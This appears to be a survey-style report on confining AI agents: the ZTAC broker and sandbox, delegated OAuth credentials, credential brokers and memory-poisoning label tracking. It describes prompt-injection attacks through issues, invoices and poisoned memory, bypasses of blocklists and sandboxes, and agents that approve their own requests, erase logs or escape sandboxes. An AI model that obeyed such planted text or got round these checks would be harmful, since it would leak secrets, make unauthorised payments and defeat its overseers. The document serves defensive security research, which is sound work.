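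The agent runs in a *cell*, a kernel sandbox that lets it load its own software, read its own signing key and connect to one *socket*, a local channel to the broker. The agent can't open the project's files, use the network or start another program, and it can reach its language model only through the broker. It can still see whether a file exists anywhere on the computer and how large it is, which is a small gap in the isolation.

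The broker handles each request in six stages:

1. It *authenticates* the request by checking the cell's signature, so another program on the same computer can't pose as the agent or send an old request again.
2. It *resolves* the request by working out which file, program or network address the action would really affect.
3. It *decides* whether the policy allows that action, forbids it or requires approval.
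4. It *holds* the request if a person has to approve it.
5. It *executes* the action itself.
6. It *records* the decision and the outcome in a signed log.

The second stage sets ZTAC apart. A policy usually refers to names, such as a path or a command, because people can read them. But the effect of an action depends on the object the name leads to, and an attacker can make a harmless name lead to a protected object. Suppose the company's policy requires approval before an agent reads the password file. The agent asks for a file with a harmless name that is actually a *symbolic link*, an entry that redirects to another file. The request passes a check on the name, and the operating system then opens the password file. Hardy's compiler lost the billing records in a similar way, because it accepted a file name from a user without checking what the name referred to.

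Matching the text of commands has the same weakness, because the same program may do different things depending on its options and on settings in the current directory. Rashidi reports a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub, in which between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists failed, depending on the kind of bypass. Text matching can also block too much. In Aravind's own test of 14 tool calls, a rule against erasing an entire disk also blocked the deletion of one temporary folder, because both commands began with the same characters.

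Something may replace an object between the check and the action, which security engineers call a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. To guard against this, ZTAC's broker never opens a file by its full path. It walks down from the project's main directory one folder at a time and refuses to follow links. Before it returns a file's contents, it compares the identity number of the file it has reached with that of the file it authorised.

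The broker can do this for files that it opens itself, but a test program opens its own files. ZTAC therefore enforces one policy in two places. The broker applies the rules to direct requests and translates the same rules into a kernel sandbox for every program it starts. If the rules require approval for the private configuration file, the broker holds a direct request until Alex decides. When a test program tries to open the same file, the kernel denies access immediately, because a running program has no way to request Alex's approval. The program also can't use the network or start other programs. Alex's malicious test would run, but it couldn't read the passwords or send them anywhere.

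The broker and the sandbox each have their own version of the same policy, and the two may come to differ over time. To check for this, Commey tested 52 combinations of path and access on both. All the results were as expected, including three where the broker and the sandbox differed by design.

### 74 attacks on the cell

Commey scripted 74 attacks and judged each by its real effect, such as whether a secret reached a server or a file outside the project changed. The tests didn't need a model to choose the actions, because the design assumes that the attacker controls the model.

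| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 74 | 0 |
| List of allowed tools and commands | 66 | 0 |
| The same list with a command sandbox | 56 | 0 |
| ZTAC's broker without the cell | 12 | 13 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 |

The command sandbox imitates those in commercial coding agents. It confines the programs the agent starts but not the agent itself, and it lets those programs read any file. Ten of the attacks reproduce incidents that researchers disclosed in commercial products during 2025 and 2026. The allowed list stopped none of them, and adding the command sandbox stopped four. ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three for review.

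The fourth row comes closest to a direct test of complete mediation. The broker applied the same rules as in full ZTAC, but the agent could act without going through it. All ten attacks that bypassed the broker succeeded, while none of them did with the cell in place. In one successful attack, the agent edited the approvals file to approve its own request. In another, it erased part of the log.

Both attacks that defeated full ZTAC sent an access key to an address that the policy allowed, in a form that the broker's scan for keys didn't detect. Scanning can only catch a secret in a form that somebody expected. Commey suggests tracking data from the sensitive file to the outgoing message, as CaMeL and FIDES do, or making sure that no cell has both sensitive data and a way to send it out. Label tracking and cells complement each other, because label tracking covers the contents of permitted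 messages and the cell covers the command line, which label tracking can't track.

Stopping the 14 held attacks depends on a person making the right decision. When Commey removed the approval stage, so that every sensitive request ran, 18 more attacks succeeded. A reviewer who approved everything would produce nearly the same result.

ZTAC also stops some ordinary work. It completed 43 of 46 single operations, with 8 requests for approval, while the three configurations without ZTAC's broker completed all 46 with none. It completed four of seven longer workflows. The three it failed were setting up a separate Python environment, running a build that starts other programs, and recording all changed files in one step. The build failure is the most serious because build tools normally start other programs. Commey would allow such builds only if the operating system could guarantee that every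 program they start ends when the request does, because one left running could swap files during a later check.

The delay is relatively small. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds, mostly to write a record to disk so that nobody can replay the request after a restart. Starting Python takes 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0. A company with many agents would notice the queue before it noticed these delays, because the broker handles one request at a time, so one long-running program holds up every other cell.

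While writing the attacks and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC itself:

- A reviewer approved the reading of a harmless file, and the agent then redirected the link to a secret one before it used the approval.
- A reviewer approved a change to the project's history, and the agent then added a malicious file to the change.
- A background program could swap a folder between the broker's check and its use.
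- A program could fill a folder with an innocent name and then give it a protected one.
- The rules treated upper-case and lower-case names as different when the computer's file system treated them as the same.
- Part of a file's name could become a rule in the generated sandbox and widen it.
- A program could read a protected file through a second name for it.
- A setting that was meant to improve security broke the normal command for comparing files.

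Commey fixed all eight and added a test for each. The first seven are gaps between a name and an object, which is the problem ZTAC was built to solve. The trusted code is only 3,164 lines long, excluding libraries, and its author was looking for this kind of mistake. Anderson asked for a monitor small enough to test completely, and ZTAC suggests that even a few thousand lines need testing by someone determined to break them. A production broker has to support more tools, so a team should expect to find similar flaws in its own, and probably more of them.

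No outsider took part in the evaluation. Commey wrote both the defence and the attacks, ran them on one small Python project and used a test client in place of a real agent. Commey did not try to break Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox on which both the cell and the program sandboxes rely. There is also no Linux version, which most servers would need. Commey expects the program sandbox to be the hard part of building it, because Landlock, the closest Linux mechanism, grants access to whole directories and can't exclude one sensitive file inside them.

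### Buying a sandbox

Virtual machines for sandboxing are already a commodity, and a company would be unwise to write its own. Cloud providers have long run strangers' code on shared hardware, and *SideKernel* names two commercial services, E2B and Vercel Sandbox, that run agents in small virtual machines. But a company that uses such a service still needs this research, because a virtual machine separates the agent's code from the host only as well as its operator has configured it, and its users will want to send data in and take results out.

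Many boundaries fail because they are misconfigured. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents have escaped from containers and virtual machines through wrong settings and software bugs, and cites a report in which OpenAI describes several cases of agents escaping their sandboxes during training. Rashidi describes a benchmark in which researchers deliberately weakened containers, for example with excessive privileges, and found that capable models could find and exploit the weaknesses. In one incident that Commey reproduced, the sandboxes of three commercial coding agents left open a channel to a privileged program on the same computer, so the boundary could be bypassed even though it had no bug itself.

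Even with a correct configuration, operators need to keep the container software up to date. Rashidi confirmed a 2024 vulnerability in runc, a program that many container systems use to start containers. The vulnerability let a specially prepared container reach the host's files. The runc maintainers have fixed it, but systems remain vulnerable until operators install the fix.

A platform can make a sound configuration easier without guaranteeing it. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that runs the agent and each MCP server in separate containers. A compromised server can't see the agent's files or processes, although all the containers share a local network interface. The platform blocks network access unless a policy allows it. However, the strength of the boundary depends on the operator's settings, and the platform's developers report no measurements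 of how well it holds.

The network is harder to close, because an agent with no connections can do little. It has to reach its model, and a coding agent usually needs package libraries and documentation too. The common solution is a list of allowed addresses, but Wang and Zheng point out that an attacker may control something behind an allowed address. Alex's company has this problem because its agent must reach the code-hosting site to read issues, and it could publish the passwords in public comments on the same site.

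Wang and Zheng's Sandlock can check a web request's type and the exact page it addresses. A policy could let the agent read issues while refusing any request that posts a comment. Most web traffic is encrypted, so this works only if the operator installs a certificate that lets Sandlock decrypt the agent's connections. Without one, Sandlock can restrict only the destination.

The machine behind a host name can change. Sandlock looks up each allowed host name once, when the program starts, and keeps the result. ZTAC checks the name and port, and would still connect if an allowed name pointed to a machine inside the company. If a server redirects a request to a different address, ZTAC's broker follows the redirect only if the policy would have allowed a direct request to that address without approval.

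A more thorough remedy is to split the task into separately confined stages, which Sandlock can run as a chain. The stage that reads strangers' text has no network access, and the stage with network access never sees that text. For Alex's agent, the first stage could read the issue and run the tests, and the second could post one of a few prepared replies. As with FIDES's short answers, an attacker could then influence which reply appears but could not put a password into it. However, the agent could no longer explain a particular failure in its replies, which may be what the company's users most want.

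The agent's files also have to leave the sandbox to be used, and some will run elsewhere. Code editors start certain tasks when someone opens a folder, and version-control tools apply settings found inside a project. An agent can write the files that define these tasks and settings without breaking any sandbox rule, and they take effect later on the developer's computer. Eight of Commey's attacks used this method, and all eight succeeded against the command sandbox, whose protection had ended by the time the file ran. ZTAC blocked three and held five for review, because its rules list the files that common tools run automatically.

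Somebody has to keep that list up to date, and it can't cover everything. If Alex asks the agent to repair the failing build, the repaired build script is meant to run on other people's machines. A rule about file names can't distinguish a good repair from a malicious one, so someone has to read the change first. Until then, the company should treat the agent's code as untrusted and run it only in a separate sandbox. This also applies on the servers that test and publish the company's software, which often have more access than the agent had.

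## Credentials for the services behind the tools

Even when every action passes through the broker, the tool still has to log in to the service that carries it out. The key or token it uses is the *downstream credential*, which limits what the service will do. The key behind Alex's comment tool may also give access to every private repository, so the tool can carry out a correctly approved request with far more authority than the request needs.

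### Keys within reach of every tool

Many agents get long-lived keys from configuration files or *environment variables*. An environment variable is a named setting that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to every program it starts. If Alex stores the code-hosting key in an environment variable, the harness receives it, and so do the test runner, the build tools and any MCP server that the harness starts.

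Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, searched coding agents for equivalents of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had an equivalent that worked in essentially the same way, and 65 had none. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged mode, and the title refers to the finding that, by default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent. Approval prompts and sandboxes can restrict the agent as a whole, but the agent has no separate, lower level of authority for actions prompted by a stranger's text.

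Most of these verdicts come from documentation and analysis, but the researchers tested 25 of the mechanisms on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, using the same language model in all three. In each product, one process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, including any keys stored there. When asked to read such a key, the model printed it in all five runs under Codex CLI and in four of five under Claude Code. Under Gemini CLI, it masked the key every time before printing it. None of the harnesses blocked the read, so the results differed only because of the model's behavior. The experiment shows that an agent can read keys stored this way, but it did not measure how many companies store live keys there.

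Splitting a task among several agents doesn't limit each one to part of this authority. In all 45 runs of another test, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if the agent that started it could. The researchers were more careful with their own language model key, which they kept outside the agent's container, where a relay forwarded the agent's requests to the model.

Collecting keys in one place is also risky. In March 2026, attackers put a credential-stealing program into published versions of LiteLLM, a gateway that thousands of companies use to reach language models. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the program collected cloud credentials, model-provider keys and database passwords from machines running those versions. The stolen data was estimated at more than 300 gigabytes compressed, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities.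 A broker that holds every team's keys is a similar target, so it needs better protection than the agents it serves.

### Four ways to log in

With a *shared service account*, the company creates one account for the agent and sends every employee's requests through it. The account needs access to everything any employee may ask for, so an employee may be able to use the agent to get records they couldn't open themselves.

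*Impersonation* avoids this problem by giving the agent a token that names only the user. The service applies the user's permissions, but it can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. With *delegation*, the token names both the user and the agent, so the service can let Alex delete a repository and refuse the same request from Alex's agent.

The broker can also withhold the credential from the agent. The agent sends a request without it, and the broker adds the credential, forwards the request and returns only the response.

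| Arrangement | What a deceived agent can still do | What the service can verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared service account | Anything the account may do, for any employee | That the request came from the account |
| Impersonation | Anything the user's token allows | The user and that user's permissions |
| Delegation | Anything the token allows this agent to do for this user | The user, the agent and the limits in the token |
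| Secret attached by the broker | Any call the broker agrees to make, though it can't copy the secret | Whatever the attached credential states |

When a broker attaches the credential to an agent's request, the agent never holds it and can't steal it. The type of credential still determines whom the service can identify. A delegated token identifies both the agent and the user it acts for, whereas with a shared key, the service's records show the same account for every request.

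A valid token also doesn't show why the agent made a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between how authority passes from person to agent to service and how information enters a request, and argues that an authorization decision must consider both. A delegated token describes only the path of authority, so integrity labels are needed to show that a stranger's issue, rather than Alex, prompted the request.

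### An invoice request that turns into a payment

Delegation usually relies on OAuth, the standard by which a user lets a program use an account without giving it a password. The program receives an *access token*. An OAuth extension called *token exchange* lets it swap this token for another one, meant for the next service:

1. The agent sends a token service the user's token and a token that proves its own identity.
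2. It states which service it wants to call and what it needs to do there.
3. The token service checks the request and issues a new signed token. The "sub" claim in this token names the user, and the "act" claim names the agent. Other claims give the *audience* (the service that should accept the token), the *scope* (the operations it permits) and the expiry time.
4. If the next service is itself an agent that has to call another service, it repeats the exchange. The new "act" claim names this agent and contains the previous "act" claim.

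Suppose Dana works in the accounts department of Alex's company. At 10:00 she asks an assistant which invoices from a supplier called Northway are overdue. The assistant passes the question to an invoice agent run by another team, and that agent looks up the answer in the accounting service. The broker approves the assistant's harmless request but doesn't see what the invoice agent does afterwards, so from then on only the token limits what that agent can do.

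| Hop | User | Agent | Audience | Scope when narrowed | Scope when dropped | Expiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana starts the assistant | Dana | assistant | token service | read invoices, make payments | read invoices, make payments | 11:00 |
| Assistant calls the invoice agent | Dana | assistant | invoice agent | read Northway's invoices | read invoices, make payments | 10:10 |
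| Invoice agent calls the accounting service | Dana | invoice agent, for the assistant | accounting service | read Northway's invoices | read invoices, make payments | 10:02 |

In the "dropped" column, the assistant left the scope out of its exchange request, so the token service copied the full scope of Dana's original token. Suppose one of the invoices contains a planted instruction to pay it at once, and the invoice agent's model follows it. The accounting service receives a genuine token that names the right user, is meant for this service, has not expired and permits payments, so it makes the payment, although Dana only asked a question. In the "narrowed" column, the token permits only reading, so the same request fails even if nobody notices the planted instruction.

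Designers often require that authority never grow along a delegation chain. If Sᵢ is the set of operations permitted at hop i, then Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ. But a chain that keeps the same scope at every hop also satisfies this rule, even if that scope is broader than the task needs. Someone therefore also has to work out what the task needs before any untrusted text arrives. A token service could set the maximum scope at that point, as CapScope does.

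Even the narrowed token doesn't protect Dana from a false answer. The invoice agent could falsely report that Northway has new bank details, and Dana might send the payment to that account herself.

The record of the chain also needs protection. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes a weakness disclosed to the OAuth working group's mailing list in February 2026. A compromised intermediary can combine a user's token from one delegation with an agent's token from another, and the token service then signs a new token for a chain that never existed. In the example, the accounting records could name an agent that had never worked for Dana. Sweeney proposes that the token service issue a signed receipt at every hop, so others can check the chain without trusting the agents in it.

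The service that accepts a token should check its expiry against a reliable clock, which the agent can't provide. When Li and colleagues had a tool return a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs.

### Separating the decision from the credential

Hartman's Credential Broker for Agents, or CB4A, divides the broker into two parts. A *policy decision point* decides whether an agent may have access but never handles a credential. A *credential delivery point* handles credentials but makes no policy decisions. Hartman based the division on the zero-trust guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. A request goes through these steps:

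1. The agent signs a request that names the service, the action, the resource and how long it needs access.
2. The policy decision point checks the agent's identity, compares the request with the company's policy and the agent's past behavior, and asks a person for approval if the risk is high enough.
3. It sends a signed approval, with the permitted scope and lifetime, to the credential delivery point.
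4. The credential delivery point fetches the underlying credential from a vault, uses it to obtain a short-lived token and erases its own copy of the credential.
5. The agent uses the token until it expires, then has to prove its identity again to get another.

The agent also writes a reason for each request. CB4A stores this text for investigators, but the policy decision point must ignore it because a deceived agent could write whatever was most likely to win approval. If the log is unavailable, the broker issues no credentials.

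The separation protects the keys if an attacker takes over the policy decision point. However, the credential delivery point accepts any approval with a valid signature, so the attacker could approve requests from an agent under their control and receive working tokens. They could then misuse the company's accounts without access to the vault.

Hartman describes three ways to deliver access:

- **Proxy.** The agent sends each request through the broker, which attaches the real credential. The broker can inspect every request and every response, but each call takes longer, and the broker has to understand the format of every service it handles.
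- **Minted token.** The broker obtains a short-lived token and gives it to the agent, which calls the service directly. This is Hartman's recommended method. It is faster, but it works only with services that issue such tokens.
- **Long-lived key with scheduled revocation.** The broker gives the agent the real key and cancels it after the task. Hartman recommends this only for old services with no alternative, because the key stays valid indefinitely if the cancellation fails.

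Minted tokens can let an agent bypass label checks, because the broker handles the request for a token but not the calls the agent makes with it. Suppose the broker gives Alex's agent a 60-second token for posting comments. The agent could post the company's passwords during that minute, and the comment would go straight to the code-hosting site without an audience check. A broker that enforces information-flow rules therefore has to proxy any call that sends data out or depends on the label of its arguments.

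In the draft, Hartman also wants networks to block direct traffic between agents and the services that the broker protects, so that a compromised agent can't bypass the broker. But an agent with a minted token needs a direct connection. One of Hartman's suggestions resolves this conflict by adding a checkpoint for the agent's outgoing traffic that accepts only the broker's tokens. A company that adopts it would still have to run a proxy, though a simpler one.

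CB4A is a design without an implementation or measurements. Hartman submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, as an individual draft, so it has no formal endorsement. The first version expired on 30 September 2026, so anyone planning to build on it should look for a newer one. Sweeney's draft covers similar topics and also defines rules for chains of agents, which CB4A does not.

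### What a short lifetime limits

Although they don't make the rest of this machinery unnecessary, tokens that last a minute or two reduce the harm from theft. A key copied from a configuration file may work for years, while a thief who takes a 60-second token has to use it almost at once.

*Proof of possession* further reduces the danger of a stolen token. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the token service ties the token to the public key. The agent then signs each request with the private key, and the service receiving the request rejects the token without that signature. A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it, although one who can read the agent's memory can take both the token and the private key.

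Neither measure stops a deceived agent, because the agent legitimately holds both the token and the private key. Dana's accounting token lasts two minutes, but a payment takes only one call. Hartman acknowledges that a holder who misuses even a short-lived token can do significant damage, and recommends monitoring how the token is used.

When a task outlasts its token, the agent proves its identity and asks for another. The identity check confirms that the program is the company's own agent, but it can't detect that the model has read a malicious invoice. An attacker whose instructions remain in the agent's context can therefore benefit from every new token until the task ends.

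To limit misuse, the company has to restrict what each token can do. It could limit a token to one supplier and one amount, or require Dana's approval for a new bank account. Short lifetimes are still useful because they limit how long a token works after someone withdraws the permission behind it.

### Measuring how far a deceived agent can reach

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that the attacker controls everything the model outputs. They consider four threats: an agent that misuses authority it legitimately holds, a stolen token, an agent that acquires more permissions than its task requires, and a compromised sub-agent. To deal with these threats, they set eight requirements:

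- anyone can trace an agent's authority back to a person's grant;
- each delegation can only narrow it;
- a credential works only for the program that received it;
- credentials expire quickly;
- keys and secrets change automatically;
- a revocation promptly reaches every point that checks access;
- a log that resists tampering links every privileged action to its chain of delegation;
- software outside the model makes the authorization decisions.

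They consider the last requirement essential, since a model that controls access will grant it to whoever controls the model.

The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. They found that none of these common agent frameworks met any of the eight requirements by default. The frameworks don't claim to be authorization systems, so a developer has to add one.

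Dantuluri and Sundi wrote their broker in about 160 lines of Python. Each token carries a cryptographic code that only the broker can produce, along with a list of restrictions. When an agent delegates part of its task, the broker issues a new token with more restrictions and ties it to the receiving agent. The broker checks the token at every tool call.

The researchers compared the broker with an ordinary setup in which every agent shared one broad credential and the model decided what to allow. All four threats succeeded against the ordinary setup and none against the broker. The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction or using a token derived from a revoked one, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. The forgery test could reveal a gross programming error, but it relied on random guessing, which is a weak attack on a cryptographic code.

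A simulation also measured how much a compromised sub-agent could reach, using 2,000 random delegations in a company with 8,100 possible actions. The sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with the shared credential, but with the broker it could reach exactly the actions its task included, 1.5 on average. The ratio depends on the size of the simulated company, so the more useful result is that, with the broker, the sub-agent's reach doesn't grow when the company adds services.

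This result assumes that someone chose the right 1.5 actions. If Dana had asked the agent to pay Northway's invoices, making payments would have been part of its task, and a planted instruction to pay the wrong invoice might have passed every check. Dantuluri and Sundi's test of misused authority succeeded because the attack went outside the delegated task.

In another test, an attacker who presented the victim's program identity could use a stolen token. The researchers report that their design assumes an attacker cannot present that identity. The broker therefore depends on the system that gives programs their identities, and on isolation strong enough to stop one program from posing as another.

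Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a commercial product based on the same principles. They have not released the broker's code, and they tested it without a live model. They report that each decision takes about 2.6 microseconds, but they timed a short calculation on a laptop, without a network, a database or a cloud provider.

### Making services refuse every other route

A broker doesn't protect a service if the agent can log in to it some other way. Developers may have left an old key in a script, or the company may have given the agent's machine its own cloud permissions before installing the broker. The agent could use either one to reach the service directly, and the service would treat its requests as authorized.

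He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, address this for agents that change cloud infrastructure. In their design, an approval system reviews a proposed change, such as opening a port in a firewall, and signs a certificate for it. Before making the change, the broker checks that:

- the signature is genuine, and the request matches the certificate exactly;
- the certificate has not expired, and nobody has used it before;
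- the company has not changed its policy or revoked the certificate since the approval;
- the target has not changed in a way that matters;
- the cloud platform or the broker can enforce every limit in the certificate.

It then obtains a temporary credential, makes the change and signs a record of the result.

He and Yu show that an untrusted agent can't change anything without a valid certificate. Their proof assumes that the agent has no credential of its own and that the services accept changes only from the broker. The company has to make both assumptions true in its own settings, and He and Yu describe how on two platforms.

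On AWS, an organization-wide rule denies high-risk changes unless they come from the broker or from a temporary session that the broker created and marked with the certificate's number. The agent's account may only read information and submit proposals. On Kubernetes, the agent's account has no permission to create, update or delete protected resources. A separate check inside the cluster rejects any change that doesn't carry the details of a valid certificate, even if it comes from a developer's ordinary account. Emergency accounts can bypass this check, so the company has to keep their credentials away from every agent.

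These settings protect the infrastructure from damage but don't restrict reading. If Alex's company used the same settings for its repositories, the agent could read the private configuration file directly from the service, and the text would enter the context without a label. A company that relies on confidentiality labels has to make its services refuse direct reads too.

The researchers wrote 1,000 test cases for each of nine kinds of invalid request and network failure, and the broker rejected all of them. The cases tested only the broker's own checks, not whether a service could be reached without the broker. A company has to test that on its own systems, for example by trying to make a change with every account other than the broker's.

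The broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 136.9 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change. Even the lower figure is roughly 10,000 times the delay that Dantuluri and Sundi measured, mainly because a real broker has to contact other systems. On AWS, checking whether the firewall had changed since the approval took 85.3 milliseconds. The AWS total is somewhat uncertain because He and Yu give two different times for obtaining a temporary credential, 46.7 and 105.2 milliseconds. Either time would be acceptable for an occasional firewall change. AWS also began refusing requests for credentials at about 240 a second, a rate that a large company with many busy agents might reach.

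### Services with coarse permissions

The narrowed invoice token works only if the accounting service supports a scope such as "read Northway's invoices". Many services don't offer scopes that precise. Sweeney notes that OAuth scopes are coarse labels, so a token may grant access to a whole online drive when the agent needs only one file for ten minutes. Another OAuth extension lets a token describe individual operations and resources, but it has no agreed vocabulary for agents, and each service still has to support it.

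In CB4A's sample request, an agent asks to post a summary in one Slack channel, but the requested scope allows writing to channels in general. Even if the policy decision point approves only that one channel, a token with only that scope would not confine the agent to it.

He and Yu put a proxy in front of such services. AWS can limit a temporary credential to one operation on one firewall, but in their example it may be unable to specify which port the operation opens. The broker's proxy therefore reads the request and forwards it only if the port and address range match the certificate. If neither the service nor a proxy can enforce a limit, the broker refuses to obtain a credential. This rule is sound, but it makes some services unavailable to agents until somebody writes a proxy for them.

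The proxy has to interpret each request exactly as the service will, or an attacker can find a request that the proxy classifies as a read and the service treats as a payment. Dantuluri and Sundi avoided this problem by representing every action as a pair of tool and resource, but they acknowledge that a production broker would have to translate real calls into that form faithfully. The company also has to update the proxy if the service changes its interface.

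Separate accounts can sometimes replace a proxy. Alex's company could create one account that can only read the private repository and another that can only comment on the public one. The tool that posts comments would then have no access to private files, even if an attacker took it over. But the agent could read a password with one account and post it with the other, so the broker would still need to check labels.

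### Withdrawing permission during a task

Suppose Dana's manager withdraws her right to make payments at 10:01, while an agent is working through a list of invoices. With a proxy, the broker can refuse the agent's next call. With a minted token, the agent may be able to keep paying until the token expires, because many services don't check with the token's issuer that it is still valid. Hartman accepts that some delay is unavoidable when independent services cache earlier decisions, and relies mainly on very short lifetimes.

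He and Yu measured how long their own broker takes to reject revoked certificates. Each certificate records the value of a company-wide counter at the time of approval. To revoke certificates, an administrator raises the counter, and the broker refuses every certificate with an older value. The broker reads the counter every five seconds, and it took at most 5.2 seconds to reject all the old certificates. If it can't reach the counter, it stops accepting certificates once its last reading is five seconds old.

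That figure covers only certificates the broker has not yet acted on. Once the broker has obtained a temporary credential, revoking the certificate doesn't cancel the credential. A Kubernetes credential in this system lasts 60 seconds, but an AWS credential lasts at least 15 minutes. The broker limits the damage by restricting what the credential can do. Because there is only a single counter, withdrawing one employee's permission this way would also invalidate every other pending certificate in the company, and all those requests would need a new approval.

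Chains of agents make revocation harder, because withdrawing Dana's permission should also cancel every token derived from her token. Sweeney points out that the token-exchange standard leaves revocation to whoever implements it. Some proposals let an agent narrow a token's permissions and pass it on without a connection to the token service. Sweeney's design involves the service at every hop, so the service has a record of every derived token and can cancel them together. However, no agent can delegate while the service is down.

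Revocation can't undo a payment that has already gone through, and it may interrupt one halfway. He and Yu considered a similar problem, where the broker crashes while making a change. When it restarts, it checks with the service whether the change took place. If the service can't reliably confirm this either way, the broker treats the certificate as used and requires a new approval. A payment system needs the same caution, because an agent that retries after an interruption could pay an invoice twice.

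### Standards in progress

No finished standard covers the whole path from a person's request to the last service in the chain. Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine existing standards and technologies with their eight requirements and found at least one partial solution for each requirement, but no single standard that met them all. They also found no standard way to issue, at each hop, a token that is narrower in scope than the last, short-lived and tied to the receiving agent, with a check outside the model.

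According to Sweeney, the IETF's OAuth working group adopted a new charter in June 2026 that explicitly includes agents acting for users. Another IETF group, which works on identities for programs, met to discuss agents the same month. The IETF also approved a specification in 2026 for carrying a user's identity from one organization's systems to another's, but it doesn't limit what each service along the way may do. Several dozen individual drafts, including those by Hartman and Sweeney, address parts of the remaining problem. They overlap, and some have already expired, so a company that builds on one should expect to change its design later.

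The Model Context Protocol has gone further than the agent frameworks. Dantuluri and Sundi examined its authorization rules of 28 July 2026, which are based on OAuth. Each token is valid for one named server, so a malicious server can't reuse a token it receives at another server. The server checks the token outside the agent's model. However, the rules don't require authority to narrow at each hop or record which agent delegated a task to which. In Dana's case, they would stop the invoice agent from reusing the assistant's token at the accounting service, but not from obtaining a new token that permits payments.

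Many servers don't apply even these rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40 per cent of which offered their tools without any login. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

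## Carrying trust labels through memory

Alex's broker refuses dangerous calls because the context carries the label of the stranger's issue. In an ordinary system, that label disappears when the session ends, but a false statement in the agent's memory can last for months. *Memory poisoning* is an attack that gets text into an agent's stored memory so that it affects a later session. The text can be a false fact that the agent later acts on, and doesn't have to look like an instruction.

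### From a public issue to a code change

Suppose the company gives the agent a tool that edits code, and the broker refuses any edit while a stranger's text is in the context. A public issue about slow builds contains the false claim that the maintainers have agreed to switch off signature checks in test builds. Alex asks the agent to go through the week's issues and save anything useful. Six weeks later, Alex asks it to tidy up the build settings.

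| Step | What happens | How an ordinary system loses the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | The issue enters the context, which becomes untrusted. | The label is still correct. |
| Summary | The model lists five points from the week, including "signature checks are off in test builds". | The wording is new, and its author is now the company's own agent. |
| Storage | The harness saves the list as a note. | The store has fields for text, author and date, but none for a label. |
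| Compaction | The context grows too long, so the harness has the model replace the older messages with a summary. | The harness works out the label again from the remaining messages, and the issue is no longer one of them. |
| Retrieval | Six weeks later, a search of the memory returns the note. | The harness adds it to a new, trusted context as project knowledge. |
| Tool call | The model edits the settings to switch off the checks. | The broker finds nothing untrusted in the context and allows the edit. |

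The label has to survive all of these steps. If compaction resets the context's label, the agent's next notes will enter the memory store as trusted, even if the store itself keeps labels perfectly. The reset can also cause harm in the same session, because the stranger's claim stays in the context without a label.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an agent operating system, describes a similar attack on a team of agents that reviews and releases code. One agent summarises a malicious comment on a proposed change and archives the summary. Another agent later retrieves the summary as trusted context and releases malicious code.

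*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tested a short, two-session version. In the first session, the agent summarised an outside supplier's document and saved the summary under the user's name. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and tried to send an email. A system that checked digital signatures on memory entries treated the summary as trusted and allowed the email. The signature was genuine, but it proved only who had written the entry, not what the writer had read beforehand.

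That test used a scripted agent. When the researchers repeated it with live models and no defence, GPT-5.3 Codex made the harmful call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. GPT-5.2 never made it.

### The label on a model's output

A label survives the path from issue to code change only if every step computes a new label from the old ones. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the rule in a compact form for an agent that keeps results between requests:

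λ(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

Here s is a step in the agent's plan, and x₁ to xₙ are its inputs. As in FIDES, ⊔ combines labels and keeps the strictest restrictions. If the step calls a tool, the result also takes on the tool's own label, because a web search can return a stranger's text even when the query was trusted.

The remaining term, pc, is the label of the *control context*, the decisions that led to this step. Suppose a plan posts a fixed reply, "Please upgrade", only if an issue mentions an old version. The reply's text is trusted, but a stranger's issue determines whether the agent posts it, so the rule marks the call as untrusted. SPA applies this stricter label to both branches of a decision, and a value set inside a branch can't be used after that branch ends. This prevents the leak through skipped lines that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL.

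When a model writes something, its inputs are everything in its context. If four points in the weekly summary came from Alex and one from the issue, the whole summary is untrusted. Labeling each point by its source would be unreliable, because the issue may have changed how the model worded Alex's points or caused it to leave one out.

A source can also affect an action without leaving any words in it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) gives the example of a poisoned search result that tells an agent to submit its findings to an outside address before running any code. The agent then calls a different tool, and the call contains the user's research rather than the attacker's text. A search for copied words would find nothing, so only the combined label is still safe.

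Compaction follows the same rule because it is also a model call. The summary must take the label of everything it replaces, and the context must keep that label after the original messages are removed.

### One label for a session or one for each entry

The simplest design gives a session a single label and applies it to everything the session does and saves. FIDES uses this kind of context label within a task. Once a session recalls one untrusted note from memory, it cannot take any sensitive action, even one unrelated to the note.

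Ouyang and Hou measured this drawback with 13 legitimate actions, including bank transfers, emails and file access. Each context contained untrusted text and any trusted information available for the action. A single label for the whole context blocked all 13 actions.

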